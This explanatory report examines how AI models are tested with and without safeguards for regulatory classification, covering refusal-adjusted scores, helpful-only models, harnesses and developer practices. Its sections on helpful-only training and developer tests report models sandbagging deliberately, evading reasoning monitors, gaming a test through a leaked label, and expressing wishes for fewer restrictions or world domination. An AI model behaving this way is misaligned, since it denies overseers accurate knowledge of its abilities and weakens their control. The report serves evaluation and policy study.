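# Testing AI Models With or Without Their Safeguards for Regulatory Classification

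## What does it mean to test a model with or without its safeguards?

Some laws and company policies impose extra duties based on what an AI model can do. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, these duties apply to providers of a "general-purpose AI model with systemic risk", the Act's category for the most capable models. Whether a model belongs in this category depends on whether it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Deciding whether a model belongs in such a category is called classification, and tests of the model are one source of evidence for that decision.

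"The model" can mean several things, because the companies behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude add safeguards to their models before selling them. A safeguard (EU texts say "mitigation") is any measure meant to stop a model from giving harmful help, such as training it to refuse harmful requests, putting filters around it or checking the identity of some customers. A virology exam given to the finished product measures how much virology help a customer gets, while the same exam given to a version without safeguards measures how much virology the model can do. The two scores may differ enough that only one of them crosses a legal threshold.

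### From one model to several versions

A language model is a large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights, and developers save copies along the way, known as checkpoints or snapshots. In pre-training, the model learns to predict text from an enormous body of writing. Post-training then turns this base model into an assistant that follows instructions. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes safeguards both inside and outside the weights. xAI pre-trained the model on general data, then post-trained it on various tasks, tool use and demonstrations of correct refusals, so the refusals are in the weights. For customers who reach the model through its programming interface (API), xAI also added a fixed opening text that restates its safety policy and filters on what users type, both of which are outside the weights.

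One way to test a model without its safeguards is to use the checkpoint from just before refusal training. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* that this checkpoint may not exist, because developers may train for helpfulness and refusal together.

An early checkpoint can also have safeguards. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) added favourable writing about AI to the pre-training data, which made the resulting models better behaved. Adding it only in the last tenth of base-model training captured most of the benefit, and the method lowered the average score across seven ability benchmarks by at most 4 percentage points. In *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning*, a study from a research programme linked to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, researchers taught openly available base models to follow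 instructions using only harmless mathematics transcripts. Some of those models then often refused harmful requests, although the researchers had not trained them to.

So developers usually have to make the version they want. A helpful-only model is one they have trained to comply with every request, including harmful ones. One recipe in the same study starts with a finished, safety-trained model and trains it further on examples of compliance with harmful prompts, mixed with mathematics problems to preserve its general ability. The resulting model differs from the original in more than its willingness to comply. Among the existing helpful-only models that the researchers examined, one built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 still refused some harmful prompts. Another, built on Claude Opus 4.5, sandbagged (deliberately did badly) on simple arithmetic more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5 when its instructions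 gave it a goal that a high score would hurt. Arithmetic with a motive to fail is very different from a weapons-related exam, so the finding is a reason for caution about helpful-only models but does not show that their exam scores are wrong.

The safety-trained model is the version whose weights have been through refusal training. Developers then add other safeguards around it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes two products with identical weights, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anyone can use Fable, but only vetted people and organisations get direct access to Mythos, which has looser restrictions in biology and cybersecurity. The cybersecurity restrictions work in two steps. A small program called a probe reads the numbers that the model computes internally and flags traffic that looks related to hacking. A classifier, here a separate language model, then helps decide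 whether to block the conversation.

On most interfaces, when Fable's classifiers block a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. The classifiers fired consistently across all of Anthropic's tests of hacking ability, so the company concluded that Fable performs almost exactly as Opus 4.8 does on such work and published no separate cyber scores for Fable. Running those tests on the Fable product would mostly measure Opus 4.8.

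The last version is the deployed configuration, which consists of the weights, the system prompt (standing instructions the developer places before every conversation), the tools, the classifiers and the account controls. One set of weights can have several deployed configurations. When Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5, the safety instructions in the claude.ai system prompt improved the model's handling of harmful requests compared with the API, which had no such prompt.

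How cleanly a tester can remove a safeguard depends on whether it is in the model's weights or in the software around them. A developer can switch a filter off and on again without changing the weights. Removing refusal training requires more training or some other change to the weights, so the tester is then testing a modified model. The location also matters if someone copies the weights, because the filters and account checks stay on the developer's servers.

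Developers use the phrase "without safeguards" loosely. Anthropic's system card describes Mythos 5.1 as having no safeguards in one passage and more permissive ones in another. The model's weights had still been through safety training, and it refused malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models. In several biology tests, refusals lowered its scores so much that Anthropic reported results from an earlier helpful-only snapshot instead. Even that snapshot occasionally refused or underperformed on a small fraction of the tasks, though by Anthropic's own assessment this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

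### Capability, propensity and affordance

Safety testers distinguish between a model's capabilities (what it can do), its propensities (what it tends to do) and its affordances (what its tools and access allow it to do). Companies that sign the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way of showing compliance with the AI Act, commit to considering all three when they evaluate their models. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* gives a tendency to make up facts as an example of a propensity and access to tools as an example of an affordance.

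Refusal is a propensity, so it doesn't show what a model can do. A safety-trained model that refuses a question about viruses still has its knowledge of viruses, and a score of zero due to refusals doesn't show whether the model could have answered. A developer may therefore need to test two versions of a model to interpret one result. When Anthropic tested whether Opus 5 could run an online influence campaign by itself, the fully trained model refused. The helpful-only version took part and remained well below the ability required, which the refusal alone could not have shown.

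*Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), a study of AI agents that operate a smartphone, shows that agents with nearly the same ability can differ widely in how safely they act. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 53.0% of ordinary phone tasks and an agent called MobileAgent 3.5 completed 52.8%. In risky situations, Claude chose safely 88.0% of the time and MobileAgent 31.4%. These figures count only cases in which the agent took some relevant action, so that an agent too weak to do anything would not pass for a careful one. Across the study's eight models, general ability correlated strongly with taking a relevant action (0.906) and weakly with choosing safely (0.239). The second correlation could easily shift with more models, so the gap between Claude and MobileAgent is stronger evidence that an agent's ability does not determine how safely it acts.

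Propensities can also be tested with or without safeguards. OpenAI measured how often a model facing a difficult or impossible task went beyond the target it had permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that surround it in the product, and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, did so 0% of the time. The tester removes the safeguards to see how the model itself behaves. A helpful-only version would be unsuitable for this test because its extra training may have changed the behaviour being measured.

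A serious test of dangerous ability removes a model's refusals but keeps its affordances, such as tools. The experts who probed Mythos 5.1 for biological and chemical risks generally used a helpful-only snapshot with web search, research tools and extended time to reason. Bringing out a model's full ability in this way is called elicitation, and small details of the test can affect it. On ExploitBench, which divides the writing of a software attack into 16 measurable steps, Mythos 5.1 averaged 11.80 steps in a single uninterrupted attempt. When the test program told it to keep going each time it stopped early, the average rose to 12.61. No safeguard was involved, so a test without safeguards can still underestimate what a model can do.

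### Three decisions that use the results

Regulators and developers use these scores to decide whether a model falls into a regulated category, which risk tier it belongs in, and whether the developer may release it.

The first step is to determine whether a model's provider falls under the systemic-risk duties. The European Commission explains in its questions and answers on the code that the safety chapter concerns only providers who already do. This step depends on how capable the model is, and affordances can affect that assessment. The Commission notes in the guidance on its AI Act help pages that autonomy or tool use can be decisive when it designates a model as carrying systemic risk.

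Tiers then grade a model within one kind of danger. Under the code, companies must define measurable tiers in terms of capabilities, and may add propensities or estimates of risk. OpenAI similarly bases its top tier for hacking, "Critical", on capabilities. Under one of its two tests, a model qualifies if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them with no human help. The test does not specify how much of that ability the company's filters would let through.

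Safeguards count when a company decides whether to release a model. Under the code, it may do so only if it judges the risks acceptable. If it does not, it can add safeguards and assess the risks again, leaving a margin for the chance that somebody gets around them. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra announced that the model was the company's first to reach the Critical tier and that the company was releasing it the same day with stronger protections. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a survey by a non-profit that tests AI models, found that developers' own policies follow the same order, setting capability thresholds first and then safeguards in response to them.

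A safeguard may therefore be relevant to whether a model can be released but not to whether it enters the regulated category. Similarly, a locked cabinet affects whether a chemist may keep a poison, but not whether the substance is a poison. Legislators could also credit strong safeguards at the entry stage, but that would be a policy choice that the test scores don't require.

Bowen and colleagues show why developers need both kinds of test before deciding on release. Suppose a model has dangerous abilities when tested without safeguards. If it refuses reliably with safeguards, the developer may be able to offer it through a restricted API but should not release the weights. If it refuses only sometimes, the developer should not deploy it at all until the safeguards improve. If the model lacks dangerous abilities, weak refusals need not prevent release, but they are a reason to build better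 safeguards before the next, stronger model.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a regulator sets 100 expert tasks and places any model that solves at least 50 of them in a category with extra duties. A developer has three versions of one model.

| Version tested | Refused by the model | Blocked by classifiers | Attempted | Solved | Reaches 50? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only model | 0 | 0 | 100 | 58 | Yes |
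| Safety-trained model | 60 | 0 | 40 | 23 | No |
| Product with classifiers | 60 | 36 | 4 | 2 | No |

The ability is the same in every row. The model solves a little under six in ten of the tasks it gets to attempt, and 2 out of 4 is as near to that as four tasks allow. If refusals fall evenly on easy and hard tasks, then

score ≈ 100 × (share of tasks attempted) × (share solved when attempted).

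This gives 100 × 0.40 × 0.58, or about 23, for the safety-trained model and 100 × 0.04 × 0.58, or about 2, for the product. The results differ only because the share attempted drops from 0.40 to 0.04.

Arithmetic may not reliably correct the lower scores for refusals. Solving 23 of 40 attempted tasks gives 57.5%, which is above the line, but refusals are probably not spread evenly across the tasks. A model is more likely to refuse the most openly dangerous tasks, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. The sample is also smaller. With 40 attempts, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from the low forties to the low seventies, on either side of 50, and with 4 attempts it could be almost anything. The helpful-only result avoids these problems only if the model complies. If it had refused 15 of the 100 tasks and solved the others at the same rate, it would have scored 49 and missed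 the category by one task.

If the regulator used the product's score, the developer could leave the category by adding a filter and re-enter it by removing the filter, without changing the weights. If the developer sold a filtered version to the public and an unfiltered one to vetted customers, the same weights would have two scores at once, 2 with the filter and 23 without it.

For the release decision, however, the score of 2 is useful because it roughly reflects what a customer gets by asking plainly. A more persistent customer may find a jailbreak, a prompt or trick that gets past the safeguards, and each task a jailbreak unlocks moves the score from 2 towards 58. Bowen and colleagues therefore treat a test with safeguards on as a lower bound on the harm an attacker could do. How quickly the score would rise depends on how well the safeguards resist attack, which testers can only find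 out by attacking them.

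## How do test results differ between versions of the same model?

Developers seldom publish scores for several versions of one model side by side. When Bowen and colleagues argued for doing so in March 2025, most companies reported results from before safeguards or from after them, and each kind alone is incomplete. A model that gives no harmful help with its safeguards on may have strong safeguards, or it may know too little to help. A developer who can't tell which cannot predict whether the same safeguards will hold on a more capable successor. Results from before safeguards show what an attacker could gain by jailbreaking the model, retraining it or stealing a version without safeguards, but not how hard any of that would be.

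Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tried the idea on four models, as they describe in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a summary of their paper. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated capability with WMDP-Chem, a set of questions about potentially dangerous chemistry worded mildly enough not to trigger safety filters. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

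| Model | Chemistry questions answered correctly | Dangerous requests complied with |
|---|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 45% | Below 15% |

Using example thresholds of 60% for capability and 20% for compliance, the researchers concluded that OpenAI could offer o1 through a controlled API as long as it kept the weights secure. They also concluded that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro might be safe even with broader access, and that GPT-4o needed stronger safeguards. o1 and GPT-4o have similar chemistry scores, so a knowledge test alone would not have separated them. A compliance test alone would have grouped o1 with Gemini 1.5 Pro, which scored much lower in chemistry.

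The researchers describe their thresholds as arbitrary, and the conclusions depend on them. With a capability threshold of 50%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet would be classified with o1. The chemistry scores also come from finished products with safeguards in place. They can substitute for a test without safeguards only if the mild wording of the questions avoided every refusal and the ability to answer chemistry questions correlates with the ability to help build a weapon. The exercise illustrates the method well but measures the four models only roughly.

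Bowen and colleagues also surveyed what developers had published about their models' dangerous abilities. All of those models now have newer successors, which the survey doesn't cover.

| Model | What the developer had published by the time of the survey |
|---|---|
| o1 (OpenAI) | Results from before and after safeguards |
| Deep Research (OpenAI) | A "medium" risk rating, with a fuller report promised |
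| Claude 3.5 (Anthropic) | Results from a "low-refusal" version, without a clear definition of the term; nothing from after safeguards |
| Gemini 1.5 (Google) | Results from after safeguards only, with little detail on method |
| Llama 3.1 (Meta) | A general statement that Meta had detected no meaningful help to malicious actors |
| Qwen-2.5 (Alibaba) | Basic results from after safeguards only |
| R1 (DeepSeek) | No safety evaluation |

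At a minimum, they wanted every company to disclose whether a model had crossed a preset danger threshold, as Anthropic then did. They suggested that companies also consider publishing raw scores, as OpenAI had done for o1.

### Pairs of scores from 2026

System cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models, now contain some real pairs. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share the same weights, like their 5.1 successors. Here too, Opus 4.8 takes over when Fable's classifiers fire. R&D World (2026) and Agentpedia, a secondary site, have compiled Anthropic's figures, in percent:

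| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0 | 85.0 | 83.4 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 95.5 | 95.0 | 88.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software faults) | 80.3 | 80.0 | 69.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (working at a command line) | 88.0 | 84.3 | 82.7 |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same or nearly the same scores on three of the tests and differ by 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench. This matches the summary in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* system card, which describes Fable 5 as performing close to Mythos 5 where the classifiers do not trigger and close to Opus 4.8 where they do. According to Agentpedia, Opus 4.8 took over in 20.9% of the Terminal-Bench trials.

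If the blocked tasks were typical, and Opus 4.8 did as well on them as on the whole test, Fable 5 should have scored about 0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7, or 86.9. It scored 84.3. The blocked tasks may have been harder than average, or changing models partway through a task may have lost some of the work. The 2.6-point difference could also be chance. Mythos 5 has also been through refusal training, so these pairs show only the effect of the classifiers, not the effect of refusals trained into the weights.

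OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) comes closer to a comparison with a helpful-only model. OpenAI tested for its highest tier of biological danger with unpublished laboratory data, so the model could not have memorised the answers. The model had to predict how mutations change a human protein called SHP2, how well bat coronaviruses enter the cells of different mammals, and how a virus that infects bacteria evolves with its host.

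| Test | First score given for Astra | New helpful-only model | OpenAI's provisional danger line |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHP2 protein function | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| Coronavirus cell entry | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.75 |
| Virus evolution (lower is better) | 13.13 | 12.58 | 9.40 |

The helpful-only model did better on two of the tests and worse on the SHP2 test, and no score came near the danger threshold. The table doesn't clearly show how much refusals lower scores, because it is unclear which version produced the "Astra" scores. OpenAI says it reports results from a helpful-only version for this group of tests, but then gives one score for "Astra" and another for "a new helpful-only model". The pairs show that closely related versions of a model can differ by a few hundredths in either direction. For the SHP2 test, OpenAI put the higher of the two scores in its results table.

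### How refusals distort a capability score

If a test program treats a refusal as a wrong answer, a blocked question lowers the score as much as a mistake does. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that when Fable 5's classifiers blocked a question, independent testers could either let Opus 4.8 answer it or count it as a failure. On GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, Fable 5 scored 93.18% when another model answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures.

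The lower figure counts Fable 5 wrong on questions it never got to answer, and the higher one includes another model's work, so neither measures Fable 5's own knowledge of science. The gap between them implies that the other model correctly answered more than a third of the questions. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, included the substitute answers in its published scores. About 8% of its tasks, mostly science questions, had gone to Opus 4.8.

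Another option is to drop the refused questions and score the rest. A short formula shows what this assumes. Let *a* be the share of questions that the model attempts, *p* its success rate on those, and *q* the success rate it would have had on the questions it refused. Then

score without refusals = a × p + (1 − a) × q.

A tester who drops the refused questions reports *p*, which is the right answer only if *q* equals *p*.

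TroubleshootingBench, another test in OpenAI's card, shows how much can depend on *q*, the share of refused questions a model would have answered correctly. Each of its 156 questions describes a laboratory procedure that went wrong and asks what caused the failure. Scientists wrote them from procedures they had used themselves. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after an adjustment for refusals. If OpenAI made the adjustment by dropping refused questions, then Astra attempted 48.44 ÷ 63.46, or about 76%, and refused about 24%. Since *q* could be anything from 0 to 1, its score without refusals could lie anywhere between 48% and 72%. That whole range is above OpenAI's threshold of 36.4%, the score of a strong human expert, but a regulator with a threshold of 60% could not tell from these results whether Astra would exceed it.

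In practice, *q* probably differs from *p*, because models tend to refuse the most hazardous questions. OpenAI says in the card that it has deliberately trained its models to refuse in many of the areas relevant to its highest biological tier. The questions they do answer are therefore mostly less hazardous than the ones a regulator wants to know about.

Excluding refused questions can also make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model gets 80% of a test's 60 easier questions right and 30% of its 40 hazardous ones, for a score of 60%. If the developer then trains it to refuse half of the hazardous questions, it gets 54 of the remaining 80 right, and its adjusted score rises to 67.5%. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, reported that Astra scored 57.8% on the Virology Capabilities Test, the highest score SecureBio had seen. That result calls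 for caution because it excludes refused questions and comes from a pre-release version that was not helpful-only.

Some refusals are also hard to count. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes an OpenAI training method that replaces flat refusals with answers that stay within safety limits, for example by giving partial information, a caution or a safer alternative. On a dangerous exam question, such an answer would probably be too vague to earn the mark. A program that looks for refusals could treat it as a real attempt and leave it in the adjusted score as a mistake. OpenAI now grades Astra's handling of harmful requests by its rate of safe completions, so some of Astra's apparent wrong answers on TroubleshootingBench may be safe completions.

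### Does the version without safeguards show the full ability?

Testers can avoid most of these problems by using a version that does not refuse, but that version can underperform for other reasons. A checkpoint from before refusal training lacks whatever the model learned afterwards. For example, OpenAI's reasoning models learn to refine their thinking and try different strategies through reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). A checkpoint from before or midway through that stage would be worse at long problems, so its score would understate the abilities of the model customers use.

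A developer can instead take the finished model and train it not to refuse. The study of helpful-only training described earlier is the most detailed public examination of how this affects a model's other behavior. The researchers first tested five existing models: helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, a helpful-only version of Alibaba's Qwen3 called Jinx, and an "abliterated" Qwen3.5, a version with the internal pattern associated with refusal removed. Each model received harmful requests, questions designed to reveal hostile attitudes, conversations with deluded users, and arithmetic tests that gave it a reason to fail.

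The side effects varied widely. Jinx was often severely misaligned, meaning that it acted against what its developers would want. It suggested crimes to users and expressed a wish for world domination. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 occasionally expressed a wish for fewer restrictions so that it could help people more. Jinx and the helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 often expressed regret after giving harmful answers, which suggests that the training had only changed their surface behaviour. Most of the models agreed with users' delusions, and most kept helping with harmful requests even when instructed to refuse.

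To find out whether the training itself was responsible, the researchers applied their simple recipe, training on harmful compliance plus mathematics, to Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models. Many of the same problems appeared, and misalignment generally grew with more training. When a control experiment replaced the harmful examples with the same amount of harmless data, compliance with harmful requests stayed low and no severe misalignment appeared. The harmful examples therefore seem to be the cause, rather than further training itself.

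They then tried to fix the method. They wrote a "constitution" describing a model that helps with everything but is otherwise well behaved, and added conversations about that character to the training data. In another variant, they also trained the models on synthetic documents based on the constitution. Both variants reduced misalignment, regret and disobedience to instructions, while the models still complied with nearly all harmful requests. Agreement with delusions remained a problem.

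The variant with synthetic documents had the most consistent character, but it also sandbagged much more than the ordinary models or the other helpful-only ones. It sometimes wrote in its reasoning that doing well would interfere with its goal. Occasionally it underperformed when the researchers had given it no goal, because it had made one up, such as getting deployed. A developer who chose a helpful-only model for its consistent character could therefore end up with one that is more likely to fail a test on purpose.

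Other work suggests that elicitation can make such side effects worse. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained a helpful-only GPT-4o that had a misalignment score of 7% before any further training. Fine-tuning it on some harmless data sets raised the score to as much as three times its original level. The researchers did not know whether this would happen with other models. The finding matters for testing because further training on relevant tasks is a standard way to bring out a model's full ability.

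A model can also underperform on purpose whether or not it has safeguards. In the arithmetic tests, the ordinary Opus 4.5 often recognised that it was being evaluated and refused to go along with the test, which is reassuring about its honesty but shows that it could tell a test from real use. In OpenAI's adversarial tests, which instructed Astra to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without the monitors detecting it. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down incriminating reasoning. These results don't show that Astra underperforms without an instruction to do so, but they weaken the usual check of reading a model's reasoning for signs that it failed deliberately.

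### What surrounds the model can raise its score

A model can also score higher with a different harness, the program that runs it through a test by passing it each task, carrying out its actions and deciding what it can remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games with no written rules, in which the player has to work out the goal by trying things. ARC Prize, which runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

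The standard harness gives every company's model the same interface, and the model can carry forward only the notes it writes. The other harness, called the Provider Adapter, preserves the model's private reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long sessions into summaries (compaction). The two headline scores come from different reasoning settings. At the maximum setting, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter.

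OpenAI had found the same effect in July with GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each action, so Sol had to work out the game again on every turn. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. On the public games, Sol scored 13.3% with this harness and 38.3% with retained reasoning and compaction, both of which OpenAI uses in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex.

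A regulator who tested bare weights with a simple harness could therefore get a lower score than a customer would. Removing the classifiers raised the score of Anthropic's model by 3.7 points on Terminal-Bench, while changing the harness raised the score of OpenAI's model by about 36 points on ARC-AGI-3. These gains can't be compared directly because the tests differ so much, but the harness effect is too large for a tester to ignore.

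OpenAI investigated the harness because the low scores puzzled it. A company that wants to look good on a public leaderboard has a strong reason to investigate low scores, but it would not have that reason if a high score brought extra legal duties. An outside tester might never learn that two settings were lowering the model's scores.

ARC Prize also has a good reason to keep the standard harness, since comparisons between companies are fair only under identical conditions, and it now reports both results. The difference matters for any legal category defined by comparison with the most advanced models, as the EU's is. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* describes how a comparison of Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8% spread widely, including in TNW's own coverage, although only Sol's figure came from the standard harness. With that harness, Astra scored 62.7%. A regulator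 who compared a new model's fully elicited score with an older model's standard score would make the same mistake.

### Taking the highest result

Refusals, missing training, deliberate failure and a poor harness all lower a score. A sensible test therefore includes several versions, such as the finished model with its classifiers off, a helpful-only model and, if one exists, a late checkpoint from before refusal training. The tester gives each one good tools, enough computing time and the best harness available, and takes the highest result as the estimate of what the model can do, so a low result from one version matters little if another performs properly. This approach would also cover models that outsiders have stripped of their refusals, which become relevant once a developer releases the weights.

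The main drawback is cost. ARC Prize ran Astra at six reasoning settings with each of the two harnesses, and the twelve runs cost about $358,500. Testing three versions of the model this way would cost nearly $1.1 million for a single test. Testers can't easily avoid this expense by guessing which setting is best. With the standard harness, Astra's score fell from 35.2% with no reasoning to 17.5% with a little, then rose steadily up to the maximum setting. With the Provider Adapter, the best score came at the "high" setting, two steps below the maximum.

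Taking the highest of several noisy scores also overstates ability. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at 50%, a model's true score is 46%, and random error has a standard deviation of 3 points. If all versions are equally able and their errors are independent, the highest score behaves as follows.

| Results the tester chooses from | Average highest score | Chance that it reaches 50% |
|---|---|---|
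| 1 | 46.0% | 9% |
| 3 | 48.5% | 25% |
| 12 | 50.9% | 68% |

With twelve runs, the model scores above the line more often than not, even though its true score is below it. A model whose true score is 54% would wrongly fall below the line 9% of the time on a single run, but three runs would all fall below it less than 0.1% of the time. A regulator who worries more about missing a dangerous model than about burdening a harmless one could reasonably accept some upward bias, but would still need to know how many runs the highest score was picked from, since the bias grows with that number.

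For some abilities, the best of several attempts is the right measure. On ExploitBench, the public test of writing software attacks, OpenAI ran Astra five times on each flaw, and one working attack earned full credit. A hacker can see whether an attack works and try again, so the best of five is close to what the hacker would get. The average score is a better measure for questions such as how to fix a failed virology experiment, because someone who asks five times has no quick way to tell which answer is right.

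Taking the highest score will also pick up results that are high for the wrong reason. In an OpenAI test of protein binding, exactly one of five candidates was correct, and the test was meant to hide this from the model. Some interim checkpoints inferred it from a label in the test software that contained the phrase "single_true". Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, but OpenAI suspects that memorization inflated the result. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and instead used a different published flaw that it recalled. Evaluators therefore need to read the record of the highest-scoring run before accepting its score.

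Testers can reduce the bias from noise by repeating each run and averaging the scores for each version before picking the highest. Averaging four runs halves the random error between runs but quadruples the cost. Alternatively, testers can use half of the questions to choose the best version and setting, then report how that choice performs on the other half, so that luck in the first half doesn't inflate the reported score. This needs a large supply of questions, and expert questions on dangerous topics are slow to write. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, and halving that number would increase the random error from the choice of questions by about 40%.

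## Which versions do AI developers test?

Anthropic and OpenAI both test their models with some or all safeguards removed, and both set their danger thresholds by what a model can do, but they publish scores for two versions side by side on only a few tests. Google DeepMind also sets its thresholds by ability, while Meta and xAI adopted rules in 2025 that take safeguards into account. Chinese developers have published very little about how they test for dangerous abilities, so much of the public evidence about their models comes from outside evaluators.

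### Anthropic

Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model, for dangerous abilities. According to the system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, the company then checked whether any snapshot had held back. It drew 1,000 test transcripts at random from two partly trained snapshots, the final snapshot and a helpful-only snapshot. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older model, graded each transcript for refusals, deliberate mistakes and unhelpful answers.

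This check works only if a model that holds back leaves some sign of it. thezvi doubts that models will reliably keep showing such signs in their visible reasoning.

The tests in which OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform partly support that doubt. On WMDP, the wider question set that includes WMDP-Chem, Astra's accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, compared with nearly 100% of GPT-5.6 Sol's.

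A recent example is the model that Anthropic sells both as Claude Fable 5, with classifiers, and as Claude Mythos 5, with looser restrictions for vetted customers. Because both versions have the same weights, a single finding about chemical and biological weapons has to cover both.

Anthropic based that finding on what the shared weights can do. It treats the model as having reached CB-1, its threshold for help with making known chemical or biological weapons. It judged that the model had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Anthropic also thinks "unsafeguarded Mythos 5" can significantly help attackers who already have substantial resources.

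"Unsafeguarded" could mean Mythos 5 without classifiers, which still refuses some requests, or a helpful-only version like the one Anthropic's experts generally used to probe Mythos 5.1.

Anthropic also varies how strict its classifiers are between products. *Claude Opus 5*, by thezvi, reports that the classifiers on Opus 5 fired on 5% of a benchmark called FrontierBench, compared with 42% for Fable 5. On two tests of writing software attacks, Opus 5 came close to Mythos 5 when each had two hours, but fell behind when they had six. A regulator who tested only the public products could therefore rate Opus 5 as better at hacking because Anthropic filters it less, even though the weights inside Fable 5 are stronger when the model has enough time.

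### OpenAI's tests for biological and chemical danger

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, has two thresholds for each kind of danger, High and Critical. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. It reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it could complete the whole process without human intervention.

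For the High threshold, OpenAI uses a version that still refuses some questions, then corrects the score. It finds the refusals with probes and counts every one as a correct answer. OpenAI gives both figures for Astra, in percent:

| Test | Score with refusals counted as wrong | Score with refusals counted as correct | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (322 questions) | 55.78 | 63.11 | 31 |
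| Published lab protocols (108 questions) | 41.36 | 45.37 | 54 |
| Hands-on lab knowledge (60 questions) | 63.33 | 90.00 | 80 |
| TroubleshootingBench (156 questions) | 48.44 | 63.46 | 36.4 |

OpenAI treats Astra as High because it scores above the threshold on three of the four tests. Without the correction for refusals, it would be above on only two. The third is the test of hands-on lab knowledge, where Astra refused about 16 of the 60 questions. Its score without refusals could be anywhere from 63% to 90%, and OpenAI used the top of that range.

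This correction narrows the uncertainty on TroubleshootingBench. Astra refused about 15% of the questions. That rate would be 24% if OpenAI had calculated the 63% score by leaving out refused questions. Without refusals, Astra would therefore have scored between 48% and 63%.

Counting refusals as correct usefully prevents developers from staying below a threshold by training their models to refuse more. But it can greatly overstate ability. A model that refused every question would score 100% and exceed every threshold, regardless of what it knew. The method works well when refusals are rare but becomes less informative to regulators as they become common, which was already happening with Astra. OpenAI notes that Astra refused notably more than earlier models on some of these tests, and attributes most of the large jumps in its corrected scores to safety training.

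For the Critical threshold, OpenAI tests a helpful-only version in the areas where its models refuse. Astra stayed far from the thresholds for concern on the three tests with unpublished laboratory data. It came closer on a fourth test, which involved predicting which variants of a virus used in gene therapy would assemble properly, scoring 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI reports only one score for that test, with no separate helpful-only result.

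### How GPT-6 Astra reached the Critical level in cybersecurity

According to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*, OpenAI limited the public version of Astra at launch to defensive security work, such as reviewing code for flaws, and blocked requests to create exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to break into a system. Yet OpenAI placed the model in its highest tier for cybersecurity.

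OpenAI's Critical tier depends on a model's ability. A model qualifies if it meets the condition about finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or if it can plan and carry out a complete attack on a well-defended target, using new strategies, when given only a broad goal.

In August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI announced that its preliminary results were too strong to rule out the Critical level. The card OpenAI published with the model in September describes the tests behind the final decision. The most direct evidence came from long runs on real software in a laboratory. OpenAI gave Astra the source code of a browser, an objective, standard research tools, web access and up to 64 helper agents. OpenAI's security experts supervised the work for safety and checked the results, but they were not allowed to offer ideas.

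After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on the browser. The experts found that this copy lacked some of the protections in the official commercial release, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. In a separate run, Astra found previously unknown flaws in a hardened operating system and used one to give itself higher privileges, all within 12 hours.

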